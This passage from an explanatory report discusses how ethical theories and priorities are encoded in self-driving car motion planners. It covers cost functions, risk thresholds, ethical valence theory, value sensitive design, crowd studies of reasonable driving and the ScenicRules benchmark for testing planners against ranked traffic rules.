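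Gerdes and Thornton describe the car's responsibility as not initiating a collision, but a constraint that keeps the car's path clear of other objects does not account for who initiates a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and nuTonomy's separate rule for at-fault collisions come closer to a duty because both consider who caused the danger.

### Rewriting a duty as a cost

Designers can also put such information into the cost function. Keeling points out that an outcome can include whether the car killed a pedestrian or allowed them to die. Suppose a planner assigns a cost of 10 to each person the car kills and 1 to each person it allows to die. In the motorcyclist case, with three pedestrians, braking has a cost of 3 and accelerating has a cost of 10, so the car brakes. With twelve pedestrians, braking has a cost of 12, so the car accelerates. To make the ban on killing absolute,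 the designers could rank any death the car causes as worse than any number of deaths it allows.

Philosophers call this move consequentialising. They start with the acts that a duty-based theory permits in each situation. They then describe the outcomes in enough detail to include who did what to whom, and rank them so that the permitted acts always have the best outcomes. An agent who aims for the best outcome will do what the original theory permits. If this works for every theory, a cost function can express any of them.

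The philosopher Campbell Brown argues in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that not every moral theory can be restated as a consequentialist one. Brown sets three conditions that a consequentialist theory must meet and shows that each condition rules out some moral theories.

- **All agents share one ranking of outcomes.** A theory on which parents must put their own children first breaks this condition. So would a rule that every car must protect its own passengers first.
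- **At least one option is always permissible.** A theory breaks this condition if it allows for dilemmas in which every option is wrong. An infeasible planning problem has the same structure, and slack variables remove the dilemma by making one option the least bad.
- **The verdicts in different choices fit together.** Roughly, a single ranking must be able to account for all of them.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, describes permissions that do not fit into a single ranking of options. According to many deontologists, a person may skip dinner to save one stranger and may also go to dinner instead of saving two, but must not save one stranger instead of two. If two permissible options count as equally good, then saving one is as good as dinner, and dinner is as good as saving two, so saving one should be as good as saving two. A separate ranking for each choice would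 avoid the contradiction, but Tenenbaum objects that the values would then be useless for calculating with risks. He also doubts that a ranking that gave the right verdicts would explain why the acts are right or wrong.

We therefore cannot tell from a planner's mathematical form which ethical theory its designers hold. Keeling's distinction between what makes an act right and how an agent should decide supports this. A utilitarian, who thinks only overall well-being matters, can still believe that people do more good by following rules than by calculating. Designers who care only about consequences might choose a hard constraint because it is easier to verify, while those who believe in strict duties might use penalties because a moving car needs a trajectory even when none satisfies every constraint.

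### Absolute rules under uncertainty

Every manoeuvre carries some risk of a collision, so a ban on any chance of hitting someone would forbid driving. Giving a collision an infinite cost does not help because, as Tarsney notes, any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinite. A trajectory with a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision would have the same expected cost as one certain to end in a collision, so the planner could not choose between them.

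An absolute rule therefore needs a threshold, such as a ban on manoeuvres with more than a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone. Jackson and Smith (2006) raised a problem for such thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a separate group of ten people, and each group can be saved only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The moral theory in the example permits killing deliberate attackers but never innocent people, and the skiers may not know what they are doing.

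Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent and each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. The rule then permits each shot on its own, but it forbids shooting both skiers, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 per cent.

Driving involves far more than two such acts. If each manoeuvre has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision in 100,000 manoeuvres is

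1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

### Replies to the problem

In 2008, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith that duties are owed to individuals. As Tenenbaum explains their view, Jane and Barry each have a claim against being harmed, but there is no combined person, Jane-and-Barry, with a further claim. On this view, if a car passes 100,000 different people and exposes each to a one-in-a-million risk, nobody has a complaint about the total risk.

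Tenenbaum answers with a driver whose car contains a virus. If he drives to the shops, the virus will almost certainly kill one person somewhere in the world. Each person's risk is only about one in seven billion, yet the trip is plainly wrong. The reply also does not help someone who faces the same small risk repeatedly. If automated cars pass a resident ten times a day, with a one-in-a-million risk of hitting them each time, the resident has about a 1-in-270 chance of being hit within a year.

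Tarsney defends the threshold differently, arguing that deontology judges each choice separately, so a series of permissible choices needs no further test. He admits that this has awkward results. If one bullet could hit both skiers, a person would be allowed to fire it only if they would also have been allowed to shoot the skiers one at a time. A person would also be allowed to take a thousand separate 1 per cent risks of killing someone, each to save ten others, although at least one innocent death would be almost certain (99.996 per cent).

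Judging choices separately is especially awkward for a planner, because engineers decide where one choice ends and the next begins. If the risk limit applies to each three-second planning horizon, for example, the planner could approve every stage of a 12-second overtaking manoeuvre even if the total risk were almost four times the limit.

Tarsney also offers a reason for having a threshold. He shows that, in the simplest cases, a rational deontologist must avoid any act that is at least 50 per cent likely to break an absolute rule. He presents this as a minimum standard, and it would be far too lax for driving.

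Tenenbaum accepts that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act in it is permissible. He compares riding a bicycle to one concert with commuting by bicycle for ten years. Each ride carries the same risk, but a careful cyclist can reasonably accept the concert ride and reject the commuting, because commuting is a different act with a different total risk. In the same way, running a robotaxi service is a different act from making one trip, so a company could not justify the service just by showing that every manoeuvre met its risk limit.

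Tenenbaum also treats endangering someone as a distinct kind of act that is not defined by probability alone. In his example, he is such a bad shot that firing at a man from ten metres away might be less likely to kill the man than driving him home, yet only the shooting would count as endangering him. This view fits ordinary moral judgement well but is hard to program, because Tenenbaum allows the boundary of endangering to be vague and a planner needs a definite limit.

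Designers could also replace the absolute rule with a very large finite cost for collisions. Small risks then add up without contradiction, but Tarsney thinks this abandons most of what makes deontology distinctive.

### Limits for a manoeuvre, a trip or a fleet

Because small risks add up, it matters what a limit covers. If each manoeuvre has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, a trip with 100 manoeuvres has about a one-in-10,000 chance.

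| Period | Manoeuvres | Chance of at least one collision |
|---|---|---|
| One trip | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 trips | 100,000 | 9.5% |
| One day for 3,000 cars making 20 trips each | 6 million | 99.8% |

To keep the chance of a collision in 1,000 trips below 1 per cent, the risk per manoeuvre could be no more than about one in 10 million. It would have to be about one in 600 million to meet the same limit for the whole fleet over a day.

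Under a limit on risk for the whole trip, a car that had taken several risks early on would have to drive more cautiously later, so a cyclist near the end of the route might get more room than one near the start. Tarsney finds it implausible that an agent could be forbidden to take a risk just because it had used up its "moral risk budget". A trip limit alone would also let the car impose all the risk allowed for the trip on one cyclist, so designers would still need a limit for each manoeuvre, like the Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk.

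Designers can avoid a running budget by deriving a fixed risk limit for each manoeuvre from a target for the whole fleet. But if the target is a number of collisions per day, doubling the fleet halves the risk allowed per manoeuvre, even if the new cars operate in another city. A target per kilometre avoids this, although it allows more collisions as the fleet grows.

The limit that seems right depends partly on who is deciding. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) contrasts an individual perspective, which takes the behaviour of all other cars as fixed, with an aggregate one, which considers the set of driving styles that is safest for everybody. It argues that the choice of perspective can matter whenever there is risk, even if the cars do not affect one another. A passenger might reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million risk on a single trip, but a manufacturer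 knows that its fleet will take that risk millions of times.

The manufacturer decides how the car will act before anyone knows who will be in danger. The philosophers Karhu and Francis argue that this ignorance can justify a choice during programming that would not be justified when the system acts. The German ethics commission's comparison with compulsory vaccination relies on a similar distinction.

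### Ethical valence theory

Some researchers combine parts of several theories instead of choosing between duties and consequences. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes ethical valence theory, in which every road user has a claim on how the car behaves. The more severely a person would be injured, the stronger their claim. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to favour them. A "moral profile" determines how the car balances its passengers' claims against those of other road users.

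The theory draws on contractualism, which tests principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. It compares individuals' claims without adding them up, so many minor injuries cannot outweigh one death. It also permits some partiality towards passengers, because they may expect the car to act on their behalf.

Evans and colleagues tested two profiles in a simulated emergency. A car carrying a child and two adults can hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence, and the car's own passengers have the lowest.

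- **Risk-averse altruism** protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts the passengers at severe risk.
- **Threshold egoism** protects the passengers unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

A risk counts as severe if the change in speed exceeds a limit taken from crash research, such as 6.9 metres per second for a pedestrian and 7.8 for a frontal impact between vehicles.

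| Car's initial speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | hits the pedestrian | hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s | hits the wall | hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, both the wall and the oncoming car would put the passengers at severe risk, so the "altruistic" car hits the pedestrian. The "egoistic" car hits the wall because the pedestrian's risk is severe too. At the lower speed, neither the wall nor the pedestrian collision is severe, and the altruistic car hits the wall while the egoistic car hits the pedestrian. The profile names are therefore a poor guide to what the car does in the worst crashes, where the thresholds matter more.

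In the example, valence depends on age, a criterion the German ethics commission forbids. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that ranking types of road user by vulnerability might satisfy the commission. They also concede that the car can only estimate harm roughly, and that its choice might lead to a second emergency that the method does not predict. The ban on adding up claims is also incomplete, because when the method compares groups, it favours the one with more high-ranking people.

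### Planning without moral agency

Four of the same researchers later argued in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) that a planner makes no ethical decisions. They maintain that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding what they stand for. A planner can minimise a number labelled "harm" without knowing what an injury is. The researchers also argue that values such as dignity depend on history, education and social context, and cannot be reduced to a calculation.

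They illustrate the point with an imaginary coffee machine that decides for itself whom to serve, and gives coffee to young men but never to old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, yet people would rightly call the result discriminatory. Its designers therefore have to limit what it can do, although the machine makes no moral judgement. For cars, the aim is a "minimally-harming machine", with moral responsibility left to the people who design and deploy it.

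Their planner still uses valences. In the 2020 version, ethical valence theory applied only when a collision was unavoidable. In the 2023 version, valences also act as weights in ordinary driving, where they multiply the costs of coming close to other road users. The car therefore leaves more room around people with stronger claims. For unavoidable collisions, the chapter offers three ways to choose:

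- A **contractarian** rule minimises the largest expected harm to anyone, while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold. The car must still obey traffic law and may not endanger people who were not involved.
- A **utilitarian** rule minimises the total expected harm, with each person's harm multiplied by their valence weight.
- An **egalitarian** rule also multiplies each person's harm by a measure of how unequal the outcome is.

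All three rules minimise a quantity, although they come from rival theories, and only the contractarian rule adds strict limits. An engineer could replace one rule with another by changing a few lines of code. It would be odd to say that this changed the car's moral convictions, which supports the researchers' view that the convictions belong to its designers.

Their claim that machines cannot understand anything is more contentious, but the conclusion about responsibility does not depend on it. Even if a future system understood what an injury is, its manufacturer would still have chosen to put it on the road. Gerdes and Thornton also leave open whether machines without free will can behave morally, but they expect other road users to judge the car's behaviour in ethical terms either way.

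If the designers are responsible, they need a defensible way to set the numbers. Evans and colleagues suggest calibrating the valence weights on a set of standard cases, each with a desired result. People would first have to agree on those results.

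## Who should set the priorities, and how can they be checked?

At present, engineers usually decide which results are right. All eight research teams that answered Knox and colleagues had adjusted their formulas until they were satisfied with how the car drove. Engineers know what a planner can measure, but nobody has authorised them to decide how much danger a cyclist should face to save a passenger time. Regulators have that authority, but their statutes and codes contain no weights. Members of the public bear the risk but disagree with one another. Owners pay for the car, but their choices also affect people outside it.

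In 2016 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked companies to report voluntarily how they had met fifteen design requirements, including one on conflicts between values. As Millar, Paz and colleagues (2020) recount in *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles*, some manufacturers and engineering bodies objected that no engineering method existed for handling such conflicts. NHTSA dropped the requirement a year later.

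### A crosswalk hidden by a parked vehicle

Value sensitive design is an attempt at such a method. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide it into three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as the design develops. Conceptual work identifies the stakeholders (everyone the technology affects) and their values. Empirical work studies what those people do and want, and technical work examines how the design helps or hinders them.

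*Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Thornton, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) applies a modified version of value sensitive design to a car approaching a crosswalk that it cannot fully see. The paper considers safety, legality and mobility. Mobility alone can put the pedestrian and the car's passengers in conflict, because both want to get where they are going.

The planner keeps an estimate of the probability that someone is crossing. Software calculates in advance how the car should accelerate or brake for each estimate. The team tested the result in a car on a closed course. Thornton's doctoral thesis adds a second round of design, which kept the same type of model and again included tests on the car.

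A preliminary simulation shows how such values become numbers. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, used three scores:

| Event | Score | Value it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Car reaches the end of its path | +100 | mobility |
| Car fails to yield to a crossing pedestrian | −50 | legality, safety |
| Car exceeds 6 m/s when it cannot see a pedestrian crossing | −5 | safety |

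A simpler controller, which slowed down according to how much of the road was hidden, sped up again too early and narrowly missed the pedestrian. The planner with the three scores avoided this but was too cautious. It slowed to about 2 m/s behind the parked vehicle and got too close to steer around it.

Both the scores and the steering software caused the car to get stuck. The software did not look as far ahead at low speed, so it could no longer plan a path around the vehicle. An engineer who saw only the stuck car might have lowered the safety penalties unnecessarily. Thornton also describes the speeding penalty as orders of magnitude smaller than the cost of a collision, but the list contains no collision cost, and −5 is only a tenth of −50.

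### Sixteen people and a pedestrian at the kerb

Millar, Thornton, Gerdes and colleagues tested a structured version of value sensitive design in a four-hour workshop. The 16 participants, mostly engineers, came from companies in the automated vehicle industry. They had to decide what a car travelling at 25 miles per hour should do 100 feet from a crosswalk if a pedestrian at the edge has a 20 per cent chance of stepping out.

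Physics alone does not determine when the car should brake. The car could stop by braking immediately at about 2 m/s², but four times out of five the stop would be unnecessary. If the designers accept braking at 4 m/s², the car can keep its speed for another 1.3 seconds to see what the pedestrian does, but this may alarm the pedestrian.

The researchers gave the groups five minutes to list stakeholders and encouraged them to name at least 20. The groups wrote down the values of a few of these stakeholders and completed the sentence "[value 1] conflicts with [value 2] because …". They then tried to resolve a conflict by removing it (for instance, with a footbridge), partly satisfying both values, or putting one value first.

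Participants said the exercise made them consider people they would have overlooked, and that they could use it at work. However, they had no principled way to decide which stakeholders to consider first. The evidence consists of their own comments after one session, and nobody compared their designs with those of engineers who had not used the method. Participants also had to guess what pedestrians value, and one remarked that stakeholders might give surprising answers if asked.

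### What a crowd considers reasonable

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, asked 65 people outside the design team to compare simulated drives. The researchers, most of them at the self-driving company Motional, created 576 drives through 92 traffic scenarios. Participants watched pairs of videos of the same scenario and said which car drove more reasonably. They made 40,560 judgements about 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

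The team compared the majority's verdicts with those of a 14-rule rulebook that experts had written without seeing the data. The rulebook left 118 pairs unranked, so a small decision tree decided those. The team also trained other models, including a weighted sum of the rule violations, on part of the data and tested them on the rest.

| Method | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 82.3% |
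| Weighted sum | 79.1% |
| Rulebook plus small decision tree | 78.4% |
| Single decision tree | 76.4% |

The median participant agreed with the crowd's verdict 84.1 per cent of the time, so no method is likely to do much better. The gap between the weighted sum and the rulebook was smaller than the variation between test runs. In this study, a ranking experts wrote by hand matched people's judgements about as well as weights fitted to those judgements.

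The methods differed more in individual cases. In one pair of videos, the car hit a pedestrian in one and a vehicle in the other. Of 34 participants, 29 considered hitting the vehicle more reasonable. The rulebook also ranked that outcome higher, but the weighted sum and the random forest ranked hitting the pedestrian higher. In another pair, the car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right in one video and strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road in the other. All 14 participants preferred straying slightly, but the rulebook ranked it lower because it puts keeping to the correct side above keeping a safe distance from other vehicles. To address this problem of trivial gains, Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations below a threshold learned from data.

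The scenarios had no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the weather was always sunny. Participants needed more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, which excluded people who mainly walk or cycle. Their answers show what experienced drivers consider reasonable, but pedestrians might want more clearance.

Researchers can also study what drivers do. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (2023) presents a way to test whether drivers weigh safety against progress or "satisfice", which means accepting any option that is good enough. A planner that imitated satisficing drivers would need thresholds as well as weights. But drivers also have habits that a regulator may not want cars to copy.

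### Preferences about crashes

In the Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, participants chose whom a car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. The survey collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Participants tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old.

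Critics object that such preferences are not moral reasons. Even if most people would spare the younger pedestrian, that does not justify counting the older one's life for less. German law would forbid a car to act on this preference, however many people shared it. The objection is weaker for questions about ordinary driving, because what counts as a reasonable gap depends partly on what other road users expect.

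The raters who trained the crash policy of Mbrice and colleagues preferred inaction even where swerving would have reduced casualties. Psychologists call this preference omission bias, but many deontologists would defend it on the grounds that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Collecting more ratings would show how common the preference is, but not whether it is a mistake.

### Letting owners choose

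In 2017 the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that would let a car's user choose how it treats people in an unavoidable crash. The user could set the car to favour other people, favour its passengers or be impartial. An identifiable person would then make the choice instead of a manufacturer.

The main objection is that owners would favour themselves. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in the same year that this could leave everyone worse off, so the same setting should be mandatory for everyone. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for one owner's risk of death, in chances per million a year, when two owners share the road.

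| This owner's setting | Other owner impartial | Other owner self-protective |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 2 | 4 |
| Self-protective | 1 | 3 |

Each owner is safer with the self-protective setting, whatever the other owner does. Both therefore choose it and face a risk of 3, although they would face only 2 if both chose the impartial setting. Pedestrians are even worse off because they have no knob.

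The objection applies to settings that move risk onto other people. An owner who accepts a slower trip to save energy mostly affects the people in the car, so regulators could set the limits on risk and leave that choice to the owner.

### Settling conflicts before the drive

*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to divide decisions like this. Manufacturers already define an operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated car may drive itself, such as certain roads and weather. A value-aligned operational design domain also specifies which goals the car may trade against one another, and who decides in cases where the car may not.

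In their example, a car on a motorway has a mode in which it may choose between lower emissions, a shorter journey and smoother traffic. The driver has agreed to a journey up to 20 per cent longer, and the car has to ask the driver if it predicts with 85 per cent confidence that it will exceed this limit. It may enter the mode only if it does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds, and it hands over control if it is 70 per cent confident that it must leave within 30 seconds.

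Designers start with rough assumptions about what people value and simulate encounters between the car and other road users to find conflicts in advance. They show these conflicts to the people concerned and revise the assumptions. If cyclists say that the car intimidates them when it overtakes, for example, the designers can improve its ability to detect discomfort, forbid close overtaking, or give travel time a lower priority.

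Some conflicts leave no time to ask anyone. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a dog that runs into the road while another car approaches. The driver can hit the dog, move into the other car's path, or leave the road and risk hitting trees. A self-driving car would need its priorities set beforehand. For slower conflicts, Rakow and colleagues require a fallback manoeuvre in case no answer arrives. This precaution matters because a backlog of requests, like the one during San Francisco's blackout, can delay answers.

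Rakow and colleagues' proposal is conceptual, and they report no trial of it. They leave open what it means for a car to uphold a value. One of their suggestions is that environmental concerns take priority over efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. A car could meet that target by putting the environment first on empty roads, where this is easy, and ignoring emissions in town.

### Testing a planner from outside

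A published list of priorities does not prove that a car follows them. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and infers that it put comfort above staying on the correct side. One manoeuvre cannot establish this, because the planner might have had a low penalty for entering the oncoming lane when it was empty, or the perception software might have mistaken the puddle for an obstacle.

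A tester can learn more by changing one thing at a time. If a car waits ten seconds behind an obstacle but crosses the line after two minutes, it does not treat the line as an absolute limit. If it never crosses, the line may be a hard constraint, or crossing it may carry a penalty that outweighs any delay in the test.

To judge a recorded drive, testers also need to measure how badly it violates each rule. Xiao and colleagues score violations from 0 to 1, in stages. For a clearance rule, they measure how far the car falls short of the required distance from each pedestrian at each moment, combine these scores over time for each pedestrian, and then combine the results across pedestrians. The method of combining scores can change which drive ranks better. If one drive comes 0.5 metres too close once and another comes 0.3 metres too close three times, the second is better when judged by its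 largest violation (0.3 against 0.5) but worse when judged by the total (0.9 against 0.5).

Their pass-or-fail test compares the drive with the best that the car could have done. A drive that breaks no rule passes. If the car broke a rule, software searches for a better trajectory, and may relax only rules that rank no higher than the most important one the car broke. A car that left its lane to avoid a pedestrian would fail if the software found that the car could have slowed down and stayed in its lane.

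This test requires the recorded drive and a model of the car, but not the manufacturer's code, so it also works for a planner learned from data. If the planner fails, the test gives engineers a specific alternative trajectory to examine. A pass is weaker evidence because the search may have missed a better trajectory. The test can also be unfair if the alternative depends on knowing what other people were about to do.

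### The ScenicRules benchmark

Chang and colleagues, at Berkeley and Iowa State University, published a set of tests for this purpose in February 2026. The set has 19 rules in seven groups, ranging from collisions to passenger comfort. Users can reorder whole groups, for instance to put progress above road rules for an ambulance. Without the groups, the 19 rules could be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways.

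The benchmark contains 200 common scenarios, selected to represent several thousand combinations of manoeuvres, and 27 near-accidents based on Californian collision reports. Each scenario is a short program with adjustable quantities, such as another car's speed. The software runs each program 30 times, using the results of earlier runs to look for settings that make the car break important rules.

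Each broken rule adds 2ᵐ to an error score, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. With four ranked rules, breaking only the top one adds 8, which is more than the 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 added by breaking the other three. The team divides the total by its maximum, so a score of 1 means the car broke every rule. The score doesn't measure how badly the car broke each rule.

The team tested a simple rule-based planner that follows a given path and a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

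| Scenarios | Average error, rule-based planner | Average error, learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | 0.265 | 0.105 |

The learned policy did worse in common scenarios but much better in near-accidents, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden. The two drivers broke at least one rule in 77 to 99 per cent of runs, depending on the type of scenario. These figures do not estimate how often they would break rules in ordinary driving, because the software searched for failures and even minor breaches counted.

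The team also checked its rulebook against the Reasonable Crowd judgements and found 80.9 per cent agreement. Agreement rose to about 86 per cent when the team chose the best order of groups for each scenario separately. That gain appears to reflect how well a ranking can fit known answers, not how well it would predict new ones. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The standard ranking favoured changing lanes to restore the gap, but most people wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had closed the gap themselves.

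The wording of a rule can matter as much as its rank. When the team required only the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, to stay on the correct side of the road, 69 verdicts changed. Redefining which vehicles count as in front or to the side changed only 23 verdicts but changed the deciding rule in 251 comparisons. Two auditors who use the same order of priorities but define a term differently could therefore reach nearly the same verdicts and give different explanations for many of them.

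### Inspection and repair after an incident

Suppose a car has passed a stopped school bus. If stopping was a hard constraint, investigators can look for when the car broke it, then check whether the software failed to recognise the bus or relaxed the constraint. If the planner ranked its rules, they can also identify the higher rule that took priority over stopping. If it used a weighted sum, they need every term for every trajectory the planner considered, and they may find that several small costs together exceeded the penalty for not stopping.

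Changing a weight is quickest because an engineer edits only one number, but this can alter driving wherever that cost term matters. Moving a rule up a ranking has a clearer purpose, although it can also change choices in unrelated scenes. Adding a constraint reliably removes the unwanted trajectory but may leave the car with no permitted trajectory. Engineers therefore have to rerun old scenarios after any of these changes. If a planner's choices must be explained to outsiders, a ranking with published violation measures seems the best starting point, with constraints for the few limits that regulators want to verify directly.

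All three depend on good records. Rakow and colleagues note that if a car logs only distance and speed, engineers may never learn that splashing water was what upset a cyclist. The controller with four penalty tiers could log its slack variables, but because all the rules in a tier share one variable, engineers could tell from the log only which tier was violated, not which rule.

Helou and colleagues judge their own rulebook to be by far the most interpretable of the models they studied. Neither they nor Chang and colleagues tested whether investigators find a fault faster in a ranking than in a set of weights, or whether fixing a ranking causes fewer new faults. There is even less evidence about commercial cars. Both drivers in the ScenicRules tests were research software, and outsiders can run a company's planner through the same scenarios only if the company gives them access to it.
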